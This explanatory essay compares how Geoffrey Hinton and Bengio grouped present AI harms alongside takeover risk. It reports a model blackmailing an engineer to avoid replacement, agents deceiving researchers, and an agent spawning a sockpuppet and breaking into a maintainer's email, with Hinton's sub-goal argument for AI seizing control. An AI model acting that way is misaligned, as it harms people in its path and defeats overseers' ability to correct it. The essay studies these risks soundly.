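# How Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio grouped present AI harms with existential risk in their lectures

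## The two scientists, the two research communities and the record of the lectures

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists whose research helped establish deep learning, the method behind nearly all current artificial intelligence. A deep-learning system is a neural network, a large set of simple connected units that learns from examples by changing the strengths of its connections. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field. In 2023 both began to warn the public about AI. Many of their talks listed job loss, disinformation and autonomous weapons alongside the danger that AI systems escape human control and end human life. Until then, two separate groups of researchers had mostly worked on these two kinds of risk. People still disagree about whether listing them together brought the groups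 closer or blurred the distinction between problems that need different remedies.

Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. He helped to introduce backpropagation, which calculates how to change each connection in a neural network to reduce the network's errors. According to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, he worked half-time for Google from 2013 to 2023. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 and expected it to help his warnings. The University of Toronto Mississauga's *As his public stature grows* quotes him as saying: "It will make people take me more seriously." Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. He has also led the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that 30 countries commissioned for policymakers.

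### What changed in early 2023

Long before 2023, Hinton worried about what people would do with AI. He hated autonomous weapons and feared that leaders such as Vladimir Putin would use AI to produce fake news, but he had "kind of ignored the existential threat", he told Lazarus (2023) in *The godfather of AI*. For 49 of his 50 years in the field, he believed that brains learned better than computers and that machines would improve as they became more like brains. He gave up that belief during February 2023, in what TIME's *Geoffrey Hinton* calls a "slow eureka moment".

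Hinton's concern about AI grew out of an engineering problem. He was trying to work out how analog hardware could run a large language model on about 30 watts, roughly what a brain uses, instead of megawatts. His abstract for a Cambridge lecture in May 2023, on the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) page, describes the trade-off. An analog machine saves energy by using the electrical quirks of its particular hardware. What it learns works only on that hardware and is lost when the hardware fails, and another machine can acquire the knowledge only by slowly learning to imitate the first one's outputs. Brains have the same limitation. A digital model is a set of numbers that works identically on any suitable computer, so engineers can run many copies on different data, average the changes each copy computes, and apply the average to all of them.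 Every copy then benefits from the data given to the others. Hinton put the exchange between copies at trillions of bits, while Bengio put the capacity of human speech at 39 bits per second.

Two observations led Hinton to conclude that the digital learning procedure might be better than the brain's. Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which shocked him. And GPT-4, with at most a trillion connections to the brain's 100 trillion, knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, took this comparison from an interview Hinton had given to MIT Technology Review. At a conference the same week, Hinton put the factor at a thousand, so the number is only rough. These observations concern how much such systems can learn. Hinton needed a separate argument about whether they would also seek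 control over people.

Bengio had already worked on the social harms of AI. He had studied biases that could lead to discrimination, helped bring about the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018, and led a working group on responsible AI for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, from 2020 to 2022. He had also read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of superhuman AI. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls that he understood Russell's argument but didn't change course, because human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away.

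When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4 then reasoned visibly better, and he thought OpenAI had probably changed little except the computing power, data and training time. He had spent more than two years working on a training method meant to supply the deliberate reasoning that such models lacked, so he had his own reasons to think the remaining gap might close. He lowered his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He said in Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems* that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier.

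After this reasoning, the 2023 essay mentions Bengio's grandchild, who was 20 months old, as the reason he could not dismiss its conclusion. Two years later he gave the child more weight. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) said that he had not taken the safety arguments seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild, and that love rather than fear had made him change direction. The two accounts are compatible, but the earlier one is closer to the events and much fuller on the technical grounds, and a listener who knew only the later one would underrate those grounds.

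### AI ethics and AI safety

AI ethics researchers mainly study the harm that AI systems do in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. AI safety researchers mainly try to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the ethics community to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. They trace the safety community to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and to the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned their worries into engineering problems, such as how to stop a system from gaming its reward. When a system fails, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to look at the institutions that built and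 deployed it and at the past inequalities reflected in its data.

The communities also differ over evidence. Ethics researchers can usually point to a system in use and to people whom it has treated worse than others. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, observed that people give this relative certainty as one reason for working on present problems. Safety researchers cannot wait for the disaster they fear. They have to show that it will not happen, even though it may be rare and an advanced system might behave well only while someone is testing it. A success rate of 99.9 per cent is excellent in most AI research, but Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that the remaining 0.1 per cent is what matters in safety work. The field therefore relies on hostile testing, laboratory demonstrations and a good deal of argument,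 and outsiders seldom check the results. Navaie coded ten papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. The sample was small and had only one coder, and the statistical margin allows for up to 28 per cent of papers citing such a check.

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) collected the complaints that AI ethics and AI safety researchers make about each other. Ethics researchers object that safety researchers attach probabilities to catastrophes without data. Safety researchers object that their critics dismiss uncontrollable AI without an argument, and often with an insult. Bristow and colleagues also warn that the two camps are partly stereotypes, since many researchers fit neither, and someone whom the police wrongly suspect because of a biased system would certainly call that a safety issue.

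Roytburg and Miller measured the separation between the two communities in 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors from the same community. However, they sorted papers and authors by keywords, and 51 per cent of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both vocabularies, so the communities are less separate than the first figure suggests.

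Hostility between the two research communities was on record well before Hinton and Bengio spoke up. In 2020 Prunkl and Whittlestone described one side calling long-term worries overblown and a distraction from real problems, while some on the other side held that long-term problems far outweighed nearer ones. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, brought the dispute into the newspapers. Bengio was listed first among its prominent signatories. The letter raised both kinds of concern. In the passage reprinted in Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs*, the signatories asked about propaganda and the automation of jobs before they asked about losing control of civilisation.

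Naming present harms in the letter did not win over the ethics researchers whose work it cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied within days. They agreed with several recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, but called these "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype" in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by a research institute that Gebru founded, blames the harms on the people and corporations who deploy automated systems, not on imagined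 digital minds. Hinton left Google and began his round of interviews about a month later.

### Four terms

*Existential risk* means a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Hinton gave an example at the EmTech Digital conference in May 2023, when he said that digital intelligences might keep people around for a while to run the power stations, but perhaps not afterwards (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*).

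A *near-term harm* is one that AI already causes, or that people expect it to cause within a few years, without exceeding human intelligence. In December 2022, a user got ChatGPT to write code that classified only white or Asian men as good scientists. "Near-term" describes when a harm begins, so discrimination like this could still last for decades.

*Misuse* is harm that people do by using AI for bad ends while they remain in charge of it, as when a government fills another country's election campaign with fabricated news. In a *loss of control*, AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer correct or stop them; takeover is the extreme case. Hinton expects loss of control because more control helps with almost any goal, so a system given the ability to create subgoals, which are intermediate steps toward a larger goal, will adopt control as one of them. A system much cleverer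 than people could gain control without operating any machinery, by persuading people to act for it.

These four terms overlap. Existential risk is defined by severity, near-term harm by timing, and misuse and loss of control by who is acting. In his 2025 talk, Bengio describes a case in which a person who wants humanity gone obtains a very powerful model and instructs it to pursue goals hostile to people. This case starts as misuse and could end as loss of control and extinction.

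### Lectures, interviews and press reports as evidence

The records of what Hinton and Bengio said vary widely in quality. A prepared lecture is the best evidence of how a speaker grouped the risks, because he chose the order and the headings. Bengio's 2025 talk was a prepared lecture, as were Hinton's at Cambridge in 2023, at Oxford in February 2024 (the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024)) and at Bristol in 2025. Abstracts are weaker evidence. The abstract for the Cambridge lecture deals with digital and analog computation and lists no social harms. This shows what Hinton took his theme to be, but he may still have discussed those harms in the lecture.

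Interviewers shape the answers they get, on stage or in a studio, so an interview is good evidence of what worries a speaker but poor evidence of how he ranks those worries. Steven Bartlett asked Hinton to list his top concerns and promised to write them all down, according to the transcript in The Singju Post, so the question itself called for a list. In Geneva in May 2024, the journalist Nicholas Thompson chose the order of topics and announced it in advance, with AI's benefits first, then its harms, and regulation last. He also offered Hinton a comparison with the Corleone brothers of *The Godfather*, in which Bengio thought AI was dangerous and Hinton thought it was extremely dangerous. Hinton declined the comparison and said that he and Bengio had very similar views.

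Reporters then rearrange the answers. At the Collision conference in Toronto on 28 June 2023, also in conversation with Thompson, Hinton named six dangers, ranging from biased systems to human extinction. CTV News' *Godfather of AI shares 6 ways the tech might harm humans* numbers them, with existential risk fifth and fake news sixth. But the fifth entry begins with "Finally", which seems to be left over from a different order. The University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves* and the Canadian Press report in Cornwall Seaway News, *World entering 'period of uncertainty' as AI makes advances*, both put existential risk last and list the other five in the same order. Hall (2023), in *Six Areas of Concern from the 'Godfather of AI'*, also ends with existential risk but moves military robots up to second place. Hemmadi (2023), in *Existential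 risk of AI is 'not just science fiction'*, begins with it and treats the rest as "five other categories". CTV's numbering is therefore not evidence of Hinton's own order. The university and the news agency probably come closest to what the audience heard, though even a spoken order need not be a ranking. Evidence of a ranking has to come from Hinton's own comparisons, such as his remark that bias is relatively easy to fix compared with the other harms, which Hall and Hemmadi both quote in nearly the same words.

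Headlines and summaries require even more caution. Bengio disowned a May 2023 BBC headline that described him as feeling "lost" over his life's work; he had spoken of an emotional challenge. TIME reports that Hinton has regrets about helping to create the technology, while Lazarus quotes him as saying "I don't really have regrets". Many profiles say that he left Google to speak freely. He has given that as one of several reasons, including that he was 75 and planned to retire anyway.

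That last correction comes from the Geneva interview, whose transcript also contains errors. Software produced the text in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), and the publisher does not guarantee its accuracy. The transcript calls the Turing Award the "Turin Prize" and turns a question about interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, into one about "interoperability". These errors are easy to spot because they make no sense. A dropped "not" would be harder to catch, so where an argument depends on a single word, only the recording can confirm what was said.

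## The risks Hinton listed and the line he drew between misuse and takeover

Hinton did not always present his warnings as a list. He gave two academic lectures in 2023, and the published descriptions of both discuss superintelligence but not nearer harms. In the Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023), his Cambridge hosts announced a talk on the risks of AI, but the abstract covered only computation and superintelligence. On 27 October, Hinton spoke at the University of Toronto's Convocation Hall. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* (2023), he discussed how digital and biological intelligence differ, whether chatbots understand what they are doing or have subjective experience, and the existential risk. His best guess was that AI would take over, and he hoped he was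 wrong. The account does not mention jobs, disinformation or weapons.

Hinton gave the Toronto lecture and, four months later, the Romanes Lecture at Oxford under the same title, "Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence?" At Oxford he did list near-term harms. The student newspaper's report, Cherwell's *“Godfather of AI” gives lecture on AI and its risks*, quotes his opening promise of a "genuine public lecture", and he may have added the list because he expected a general audience. Or he may have listed them in Toronto too, and the institute's reporter left them out.

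### Nine risks on seven occasions

At the Collision conference in June 2023, Hinton listed six dangers: bias, joblessness, echo chambers, fake news, "battle robots" and existential risk. He blamed echo chambers on large companies that get people to click by showing them content that makes them indignant. CTV News reported that he left open whether AI would make this better or worse. He thought language models might replace people who produce text. Thompson, his interviewer, said some economists think new technology changes jobs more than it abolishes them. Hinton replied that "superintelligence will be a new situation that never happened before", according to the University of Toronto, and that he didn't see how anyone could confidently predict that there would be enough new jobs. CTV News also quoted Anil Verma, a Toronto professor emeritus of industrial relations, who expected employers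 to gradually automate single tasks.

In this first list, only fake news and battle robots involve someone who sets out to deceive or hurt people. Bias comes from skewed training data, joblessness from employers who find AI more productive, and echo chambers from companies competing for attention.

Hinton's longest recorded list of risks comes from his Romanes Lecture of 19 February 2024. *We might be doomed, but it's not a new idea* (Lofthouse, 2024) lists them as faked voices and videos, job losses, mass surveillance, lethal autonomous weapons, cybercrime, deliberate pandemics, discrimination and the existential threat. Hinton feared that job losses could feed angry populism and a drift towards fascism, and that surveillance of the kind China already practises would become normal in many countries. Cherwell also reports his remark that the United States was planning for half of its military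 to be "robot soldiers" by 2030.

Cherwell lists only five of Lofthouse's eight items, however, and the University of Oxford's report lists only takeover, jobs and misinformation. It omits pandemics, which Hinton also mentioned. A gap in the table below is therefore weaker evidence than an entry, at least where the source is a journalist's report rather than a full text.

In Geneva on 31 May 2024, Thompson asked Hinton to set the existential threat aside and name one or two fears for the next 12 months. According to Digital Watch's transcript, Hinton chose cybercrime, which he said he knew very little about, and fake videos that corrupt elections. He had heard the computer scientist Dawn Song say that phishing attacks, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords or money, had risen by 1,200 per cent in a year. He thought chatbots had removed the spelling mistakes that used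 to give such messages away. He repeated the figure in Stockholm that December and said that language models were probably the main reason. He had the figure second-hand and was guessing at the explanation, so neither is good evidence of how much harm AI had done. In Geneva he also discussed bias and job loss when Thompson asked about them.

Three weeks later Hinton returned to Collision, this time with the novelist Stephen Marche as moderator. CTV News' *Job losses and killer robots* (2024) quotes him listing surveillance, autonomous weapons, fake videos and job losses, then cybercrime and bioterrorism, and "finally, the existential threat that it will go rogue and take over". Marche asked him which one he wanted to handle first.

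The table adds Hinton's two lists from Nobel week in December 2024 and a January 2026 statement to the University of Toronto. "Asked" marks a risk he discussed because the interviewer brought it up.

| Risk | Collision, June 2023 | Romanes Lecture, Feb 2024 | Geneva, May 2024 | Collision, June 2024 | Nobel interview, 6 Dec 2024 | Nobel banquet speech, 10 Dec 2024 | Toronto statement, Jan 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
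| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Yes | Asked | – | Yes | – | – |
| Job loss, inequality | Yes | Yes | Asked | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Echo chambers | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Fake news, fake videos | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes (corrupted elections) |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Surveillance | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Cyberattacks, cybercrime | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
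| Engineered viruses | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| AI takeover | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Takeover is the only risk that Hinton raised on all seven occasions. Surveillance, cyberattacks and engineered viruses were all missing from his list in June 2023 but appeared together in February 2024, and cyberattacks are in every list from then on. Each of these has an obvious culprit, such as an authoritarian government, a criminal gang or a terrorist. Hinton listed echo chambers and bias, where a culprit is harder to name, less often over time. By June 2024, the word "misuse" fit most of his list, since five of the six risks besides takeover involved somebody who meant harm. The exception was job loss. A year earlier, two of the five risks besides takeover had involved such a person.

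Hinton had not dropped the risks he listed less often, though. He left bias off the list in June 2024 but included it again in December, and he brought back echo chambers that same week.

### The Nobel interview and the Nobel speech

On 6 December 2024, an interviewer in Stockholm asked Hinton what the greatest risks of AI were. He listed job loss, the gap between rich and poor, fake videos in elections, cyberattacks, engineered viruses and discrimination, then turned to AI taking over. The Nobel Prize website has his full answer in *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. Four days later, in a speech of about 250 words at the Nobel banquet, he named echo chambers, surveillance, phishing, new viruses and lethal weapons, followed by the existential threat. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”* printed the speech in full.

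Each list has six risks, and only three appear in both: cyberattacks, viruses and takeover. Together the lists cover all nine rows of the table, so either list alone leaves out three of Hinton's worries.

Hinton's banquet speech raises job loss only indirectly. He told the guests that AI would raise productivity in almost all industries, and that this would be a wonderful advance if everyone shared equally in the benefits. In the earlier interview he had said outright that people do not share such gains equally, and that some lose their jobs while others get rich. He listed this first among the risks in the interview, but in the speech it became a condition on the good news. The speech does not mention bias, even indirectly.

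Hinton's omission of jobs and bias from the speech is weak evidence that he thought them too minor to mention. He also left out fake videos, though in May he had picked them as one of his two leading fears for the coming year, and in the interview he said they were already corrupting elections. A speech of 250 words has to leave things out, and he didn't explain his choices in it. Hinton did rank bias below the other harms, but he did so elsewhere and gave reasons.

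The interview also gives more detail on how some of the harms would happen. Hinton said AI would soon make it relatively easy to design a virus like Covid, so that "one crazy person can cause endless chaos". He thought open-weight models made this worse. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of these models, so a person with bad intentions could train a large one further to help design a virus. Hinton called releasing such weights crazy.

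In the speech, Hinton blamed companies for the long-term danger. He said there was now evidence that companies motivated by short-term profits would not put safety first when they created beings more intelligent than people. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, reports his later, similar complaint that industry leaders do not usually think about the long-term consequences of what they build.

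### When the harm comes and who causes it

In the Nobel interview, Hinton described two kinds of risk. The short-term risks were "mainly to do with people misusing AI", and people would still be in charge. The longer-term risk was that AI systems themselves would take over.

This distinction depends on both when a harm occurs and who causes it. Combining the two is harmless in many cases because they lead to the same classification. Criminals are already phishing, for example, while a superintelligence that seized power would do so later and for its own ends.

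But the two tests can conflict. Hinton's own example of discrimination is a model that learns from past parole decisions. If the authorities released white prisoners and kept Black prisoners in jail, the model will recommend the same. The harm is present, but the people running the system need not be misusing it, and Hinton's "mainly" allows for such cases. Misuse can also come late. In an account of the Romanes Lecture written shortly afterwards, Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of Noema Magazine, described the worst nightmare as bad actors, "like Trump or Putin" in Hinton's words, directing the most powerful models.

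In the banquet speech, Hinton grouped the risks only by when they would arise. He went from what AI was already doing (echo chambers, surveillance, phishing) to what people might use it for in the near future (viruses, weapons) and then to the longer-term threat. He never used the word "misuse", so he could list echo chambers with phishing without having to decide whether a company that promotes indignation is misusing its own product.

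Thirteen months later he sorted the harms by cause alone. "AI can cause us three kinds of harm," he said in the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026). Bad actors could use it for cybercrime, corrupting elections or autonomous weapons. Companies could replace most workers without thinking about what happens next. And AI itself could take over "because it's a better form of intelligence". He dropped the labels for time and gave job loss, which he had put under misuse in Stockholm, its own category. This scheme is clearer because "misuse" is an odd word for an employer replacing staff with software that does what it was meant to do.

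The statement comes from a press release announcing a US$700,000 gift for Hinton's safety work, and a few sentences there are weak evidence of a considered change of mind. But it fits what he was talking about that winter. In November 2025 he had appeared with the US senator Bernie Sanders to discuss AI's effect on jobs and inequality. In December, when CNN asked for his predictions for 2026, he said that AI would become able to replace "many, many jobs" beyond those in call centres, as Fortune (2025) reported.

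Time labels such as "near-term" also became less useful as forecasts shortened. In the Nobel interview Hinton gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would become smarter than people in four to 19 years. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), by November 2026 he was telling an audience in Toronto that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed. At the same event the safety researcher Paul Christiano said there was a high risk of AI takeover within three years. If he is right, takeover falls within the few years people usually call "near-term", and only its cause still distinguishes it from harms such as phishing.

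### From sub-goals to takeover

Hinton's argument that AI might take over begins with a travel example. In Geneva, he imagined asking an AI agent, a system that plans and acts on a user's behalf, to get him from Europe to North America. The agent first has to work out how to get him to the airport, which is a kind of sub-goal Hinton called innocuous. Intelligent agents need sub-goals so they can solve one part of a problem without having to consider everything else.

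The risk of takeover arises because gaining more control is a useful sub-goal for nearly any task. The system Hinton described in Geneva works out that if it controlled everything, it could give people what they want without their having any control. He added that the system would probably be right. This part of his argument does not assume that the system lusts for power or bears any ill will.

At a public lecture in Hobart, Australia, in January 2026, Hinton named staying alive as a further sub-goal. The source is an unsigned web summary, *Geoffrey Hinton: AI and Our Future* (2026), so the wording may not be his. But *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that he made the same point to The Atlantic in September, saying that an AI may act to ensure its own survival so that it can carry out its mission. In Hobart he illustrated this with an experiment in which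 a model read fake emails about an engineer's affair and the company's plan to replace the model soon. The model then threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead. The experiment is good evidence that a model can work out for itself that being replaced would defeat its purpose, but it doesn't show how often a model would do the same outside a staged test.

Hinton then argues that people would be unable to stop such a system, because he knows of few cases in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. The only good example he could offer in the Nobel interview was a baby controlling its mother, where the difference in intelligence is small and evolution had to do a lot to make the arrangement hold. In November 2026 he compared human oversight of a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", and said that the real gap could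 be much greater. A system that far ahead could gain power by manipulating the people around it, a danger that Lofthouse also reported from Oxford. The comparison is weak in that the babies, mothers and tough adults got their motives from evolution, whereas engineers have at least some influence over what an AI system comes to want. Hinton accepts this and bases his hopes on it. He asks for research on keeping AI from wanting control in the first place, since he doubts that anyone could take control back.

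Humans could lose control to AI without dying out, so Hinton needs to explain why a system in charge would harm people. In Geneva he offered little more than a supposition that if it ever became slightly more interested in itself than in humans, "we'd be done for". In the earlier Romanes Lecture he had given a reason why that might happen. As Gardels retells it, superintelligences would compete, the ones that grabbed the most resources would become the smartest, and competition would favour the most aggressive. Lofthouse heard a similar argument, in which rival systems would destroy natural resources in their struggle.

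But according to the University of Oxford's report of the same lecture, Hinton said that digital intelligence does not evolve, so it should be less prone to religion and wars. The two statements agree if he meant that AI systems start without the aggression that people evolved but could acquire it by competing. None of the three reports confirms that he meant this, and without competition, it is again only a supposition that AI systems in control would do harm.

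Hinton changed his best-known illustration between 2024 and 2026. At Collision in June 2024 he spoke of an AI that stops climate change by wiping out all life, because it "may not be smart enough to realize that's not what you meant". A more intelligent system should be less likely to make that mistake, and by September 2026 he said so himself. Told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, a moderately intelligent agent would conclude that it should get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. Yet a system could understand perfectly what people want and still take control from them, "because that's the way to get stuff done". The common reply that a superintelligence would be clever enough to know what its makers meant therefore does not refute his argument.

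Stephen Marche raised a different objection on stage in 2024. The idea that control is the best route to an outcome seemed to him "a very human understanding". Hinton had left himself open to this objection a year earlier when, according to CTV News, he spoke of people's strong built-in urge for control. But he also said then that AI would be able to derive the value of control, which a system can do without feeling any urge. Marche's objection is stronger against the step from seeking some control to taking over. Some control helps with almost any task, but a travel agent can get a customer to Toronto on time without owning the airline, and trying to seize it would hinder the job. Hinton's argument is strongest for large, open-ended goals and for systems so capable that they could take control with little effort or risk.

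Others doubted the first or last step of Hinton's argument. Aidan Gomez, a former intern of Hinton's who co-founded the AI company Cohere, expected in 2024 that AI would take a while to exceed human abilities in all areas. His objection concerns when the danger begins, and AI has advanced quickly since he made it. At the October 2023 lecture, Jennifer Nagel, a philosopher at the University of Toronto Mississauga, asked whether advanced AI might find people interesting enough to take their side. She pointed out that Hinton could find her interesting to talk to even if she weren't smarter than him, as long as she knew something he didn't. Her question concerns the weakest part of his case, the step from AI gaining control to AI harming people, and the published account of the evening includes no reply from him.

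In 2026 Hinton could also point to real incidents. In July, hundreds of AI agents took part in a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. People had told the agents to work out how to exploit a software flaw. Hinton said the agents worked out how to collaborate and conspired to deceive the researchers about what they had done. At the Hinton Lectures in November, Christiano described an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude that posted malicious code on the programming site GitHub during a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. When the project's maintainer obstructed it, the agent created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email.

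In both incidents, the agents pursued sub-goals that nobody had assigned and deceived people who were in their way. This supports the early steps of Hinton's argument well, and it happened sooner than his references to a longer-term problem suggested. However, the agents were still working on tasks that people had set them, and neither account describes them seeking lasting power over anyone.

### Urgency, gravity and the talks of 2026

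Hinton has been consistent about which risk is the gravest. Lofthouse reports that he placed the existential threat above everything else on the Oxford list, and Cherwell also reports that he treated it as the more serious danger. He has been less consistent about how likely it is. In October 2023 he guessed that AI would take over. In December 2024 he said that anyone who called this inevitable was crazy, as was anyone who said all would be fine. When Channel 4 News asked him in November 2026 whether AI might exterminate mankind, he saw "a significant chance of that" (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). These answers do not form a trend, because takeover and extermination are different events, and he could guess that AI would take over without thinking it inevitable.

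Which risk Hinton called most urgent depended on who was supposed to act. He told the Nobel interviewer that the short-term risks were "very important and very urgent", and at the banquet he asked governments and international organisations to deal with them forcefully. CTV News reported in June 2024 that he considered surveillance and weapons in the hands of political leaders the most urgent risks. Yet at Oxford, four months earlier, he had called keeping AI from wanting control "the most urgent research question". Governments can act against misuse already happening, but researchers have to solve the control problem before the systems that would pose it exist, so Hinton wanted the work to start at once even when he thought those systems were many years away.

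He also regarded takeover as the harder problem. He ended the Romanes Lecture by comparing takeover with climate change, where people had been slow to agree on the cause but the solution was simply to stop burning fossil fuels. He saw no such simple solution for AI, and warned that "no one will turn it off".

Hinton never fully ranked the short-term risks. He said repeatedly that bias worried him less than the others, but his main worry varied with the occasion. He named cybercrime and fake videos in May 2024, when Thompson asked about the next 12 months and a US presidential election was approaching. Three weeks later he named surveillance and weapons, and he named job loss when CNN asked about the year ahead.

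In 2026, reports of Hinton's talks focused on takeover and left out most of the other risks. In May he gave a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called "Are We Creating Alien Beings?", and MIT IMES's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2026) mentions the risk that AI takes over and the prospect of living alongside superintelligence, but no near-term harm. A few days later, Lichtenberg's *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (2026) had a headline on much the same theme. Field's account of the Hinton Lectures in November is entirely about control. This is partly because of the setting. The series exists to bring leading AI safety researchers before the public, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026* (2026), and Hinton was there as the host. He also still mentioned misuse. In the September interview with The Atlantic, he named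 Vladimir Putin as someone who might give an AI wicked goals, then added that a system could come to want to get rid of people "even if it's not a bad actor".

Before that interview, Hinton was one of the experts at a closed briefing for US senators on 16 September. He told reporters after the briefing that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures, whereas in Stockholm he had used the word "urgent" mainly for harms that people were already causing.

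## Bengio's groups: misuse, concentrated power and loss of control

Hinton usually listed risks, whereas Bengio usually sorted them into three groups. The version he has kept longest comes from a panel on generative AI in Montreal on 14 August 2023, where he divided the risks that worried him most into intentionally dangerous uses of AI, excessive concentration of power, and loss of control. *The Major Risks of Generative AI* (2024), published by Obvia, a Quebec research network on the social effects of AI, prints his answer in English translation.

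Dangerous uses included disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks, and chemical or biological weapons. Bengio described no worst case for this group in Montreal, but he had described one to US senators three weeks earlier. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) describes an AI system that autonomously orders DNA from biotechnology companies online and hires people, who may not realise what they are part of, to help assemble a highly lethal pathogen.

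For concentrated power, Bengio's worst case was a person, company or government using a big advance in AI to seize economic, then political, then military domination. In what he called the simplest worst case for loss of control, people deliberately make self-preservation the central goal of a powerful AI, as some already said they wanted to do. The AI would then do everything it could to prevent anyone from stopping it, and if it were more capable than people in enough areas, nobody could be sure who would win. Hinton's argument instead requires the system to work out for itself that survival and control are useful. Bengio told the senators that the goal of self-preservation could also arise on the way to some other goal.

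Bengio ordered the groups by when he expected the dangers to arrive, and added that their time horizons overlap. The uncertainty and the size of the possible harm increase in the same order. He noted one exception, the already documented human rights violations. He placed these under concentrated power because he thought more representative decision-makers could do more to prevent them.

Bengio's concentrated power group covers cases that don't fit well into Hinton's division between misuse and takeover. A company that comes to dominate an economy may break no law and may believe it is doing good, so "misuse" may not be the right word. But Bengio's groups have no obvious place for job loss. Hinton discussed it on six of the seven occasions compared earlier, while Bengio did not mention it in his Montreal answer.

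### Where discrimination belongs

Bengio had sorted the risks differently for the senators in July. He separated deliberate harm, accidental harm caused by an AI tool, and loss of control, with no group for concentration of power. He put discrimination under accidental harm, giving the example of a loan algorithm that disadvantages people of colour because its training data were biased or its designers gave the problem too little thought. In Montreal he explained human rights violations, in which he includes race and gender discrimination, by who gets to decide how AI is used. Both explanations can be true, since an unrepresentative team may well overlook biased data, but a bank can correct its data without giving anyone new a say in how it uses AI.

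In September, Bengio returned to the Senate version and gave it a more precise basis. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) sorts harms by whether the human operator intends them and by whose aims conflict. He calls such a conflict misalignment, a gap between what one party wants and what the other pursues. When someone misuses AI, the operator's aims conflict with society's. When a system discriminates by accident, its behaviour conflicts with what its operator wanted. When people lose control, the system's aims conflict with those of both the operator and society.

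Bengio then wrote that he would concentrate on deliberate misuse and loss of control, leaving aside the group that included discrimination. Earlier in the article, though, he wrote that people who face discrimination had little representation among AI researchers and companies, and that no regulatory framework yet gave human rights better protection. He also argued at length against letting a few people control superhuman AI, although he did not give concentrated power its own group.

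### Four factors that governments can influence

In his Senate testimony, Bengio explains why he treats a terrorist's virus and a runaway machine as one policy problem, starting with the distinction between a system's goals and its competence. He compares the two with a contract, in which one company states what it wants and another has the skill to deliver it. Engineers can improve the skill without improving the goals. A malicious user can make a competent system pursue a harmful goal just by changing its instructions, for example from summarising a report to producing disinformation. A well-meaning user can cause the same problem by stating a goal badly, because nobody can list every circumstance in advance, and the system may then satisfy the wording but defeat the purpose.

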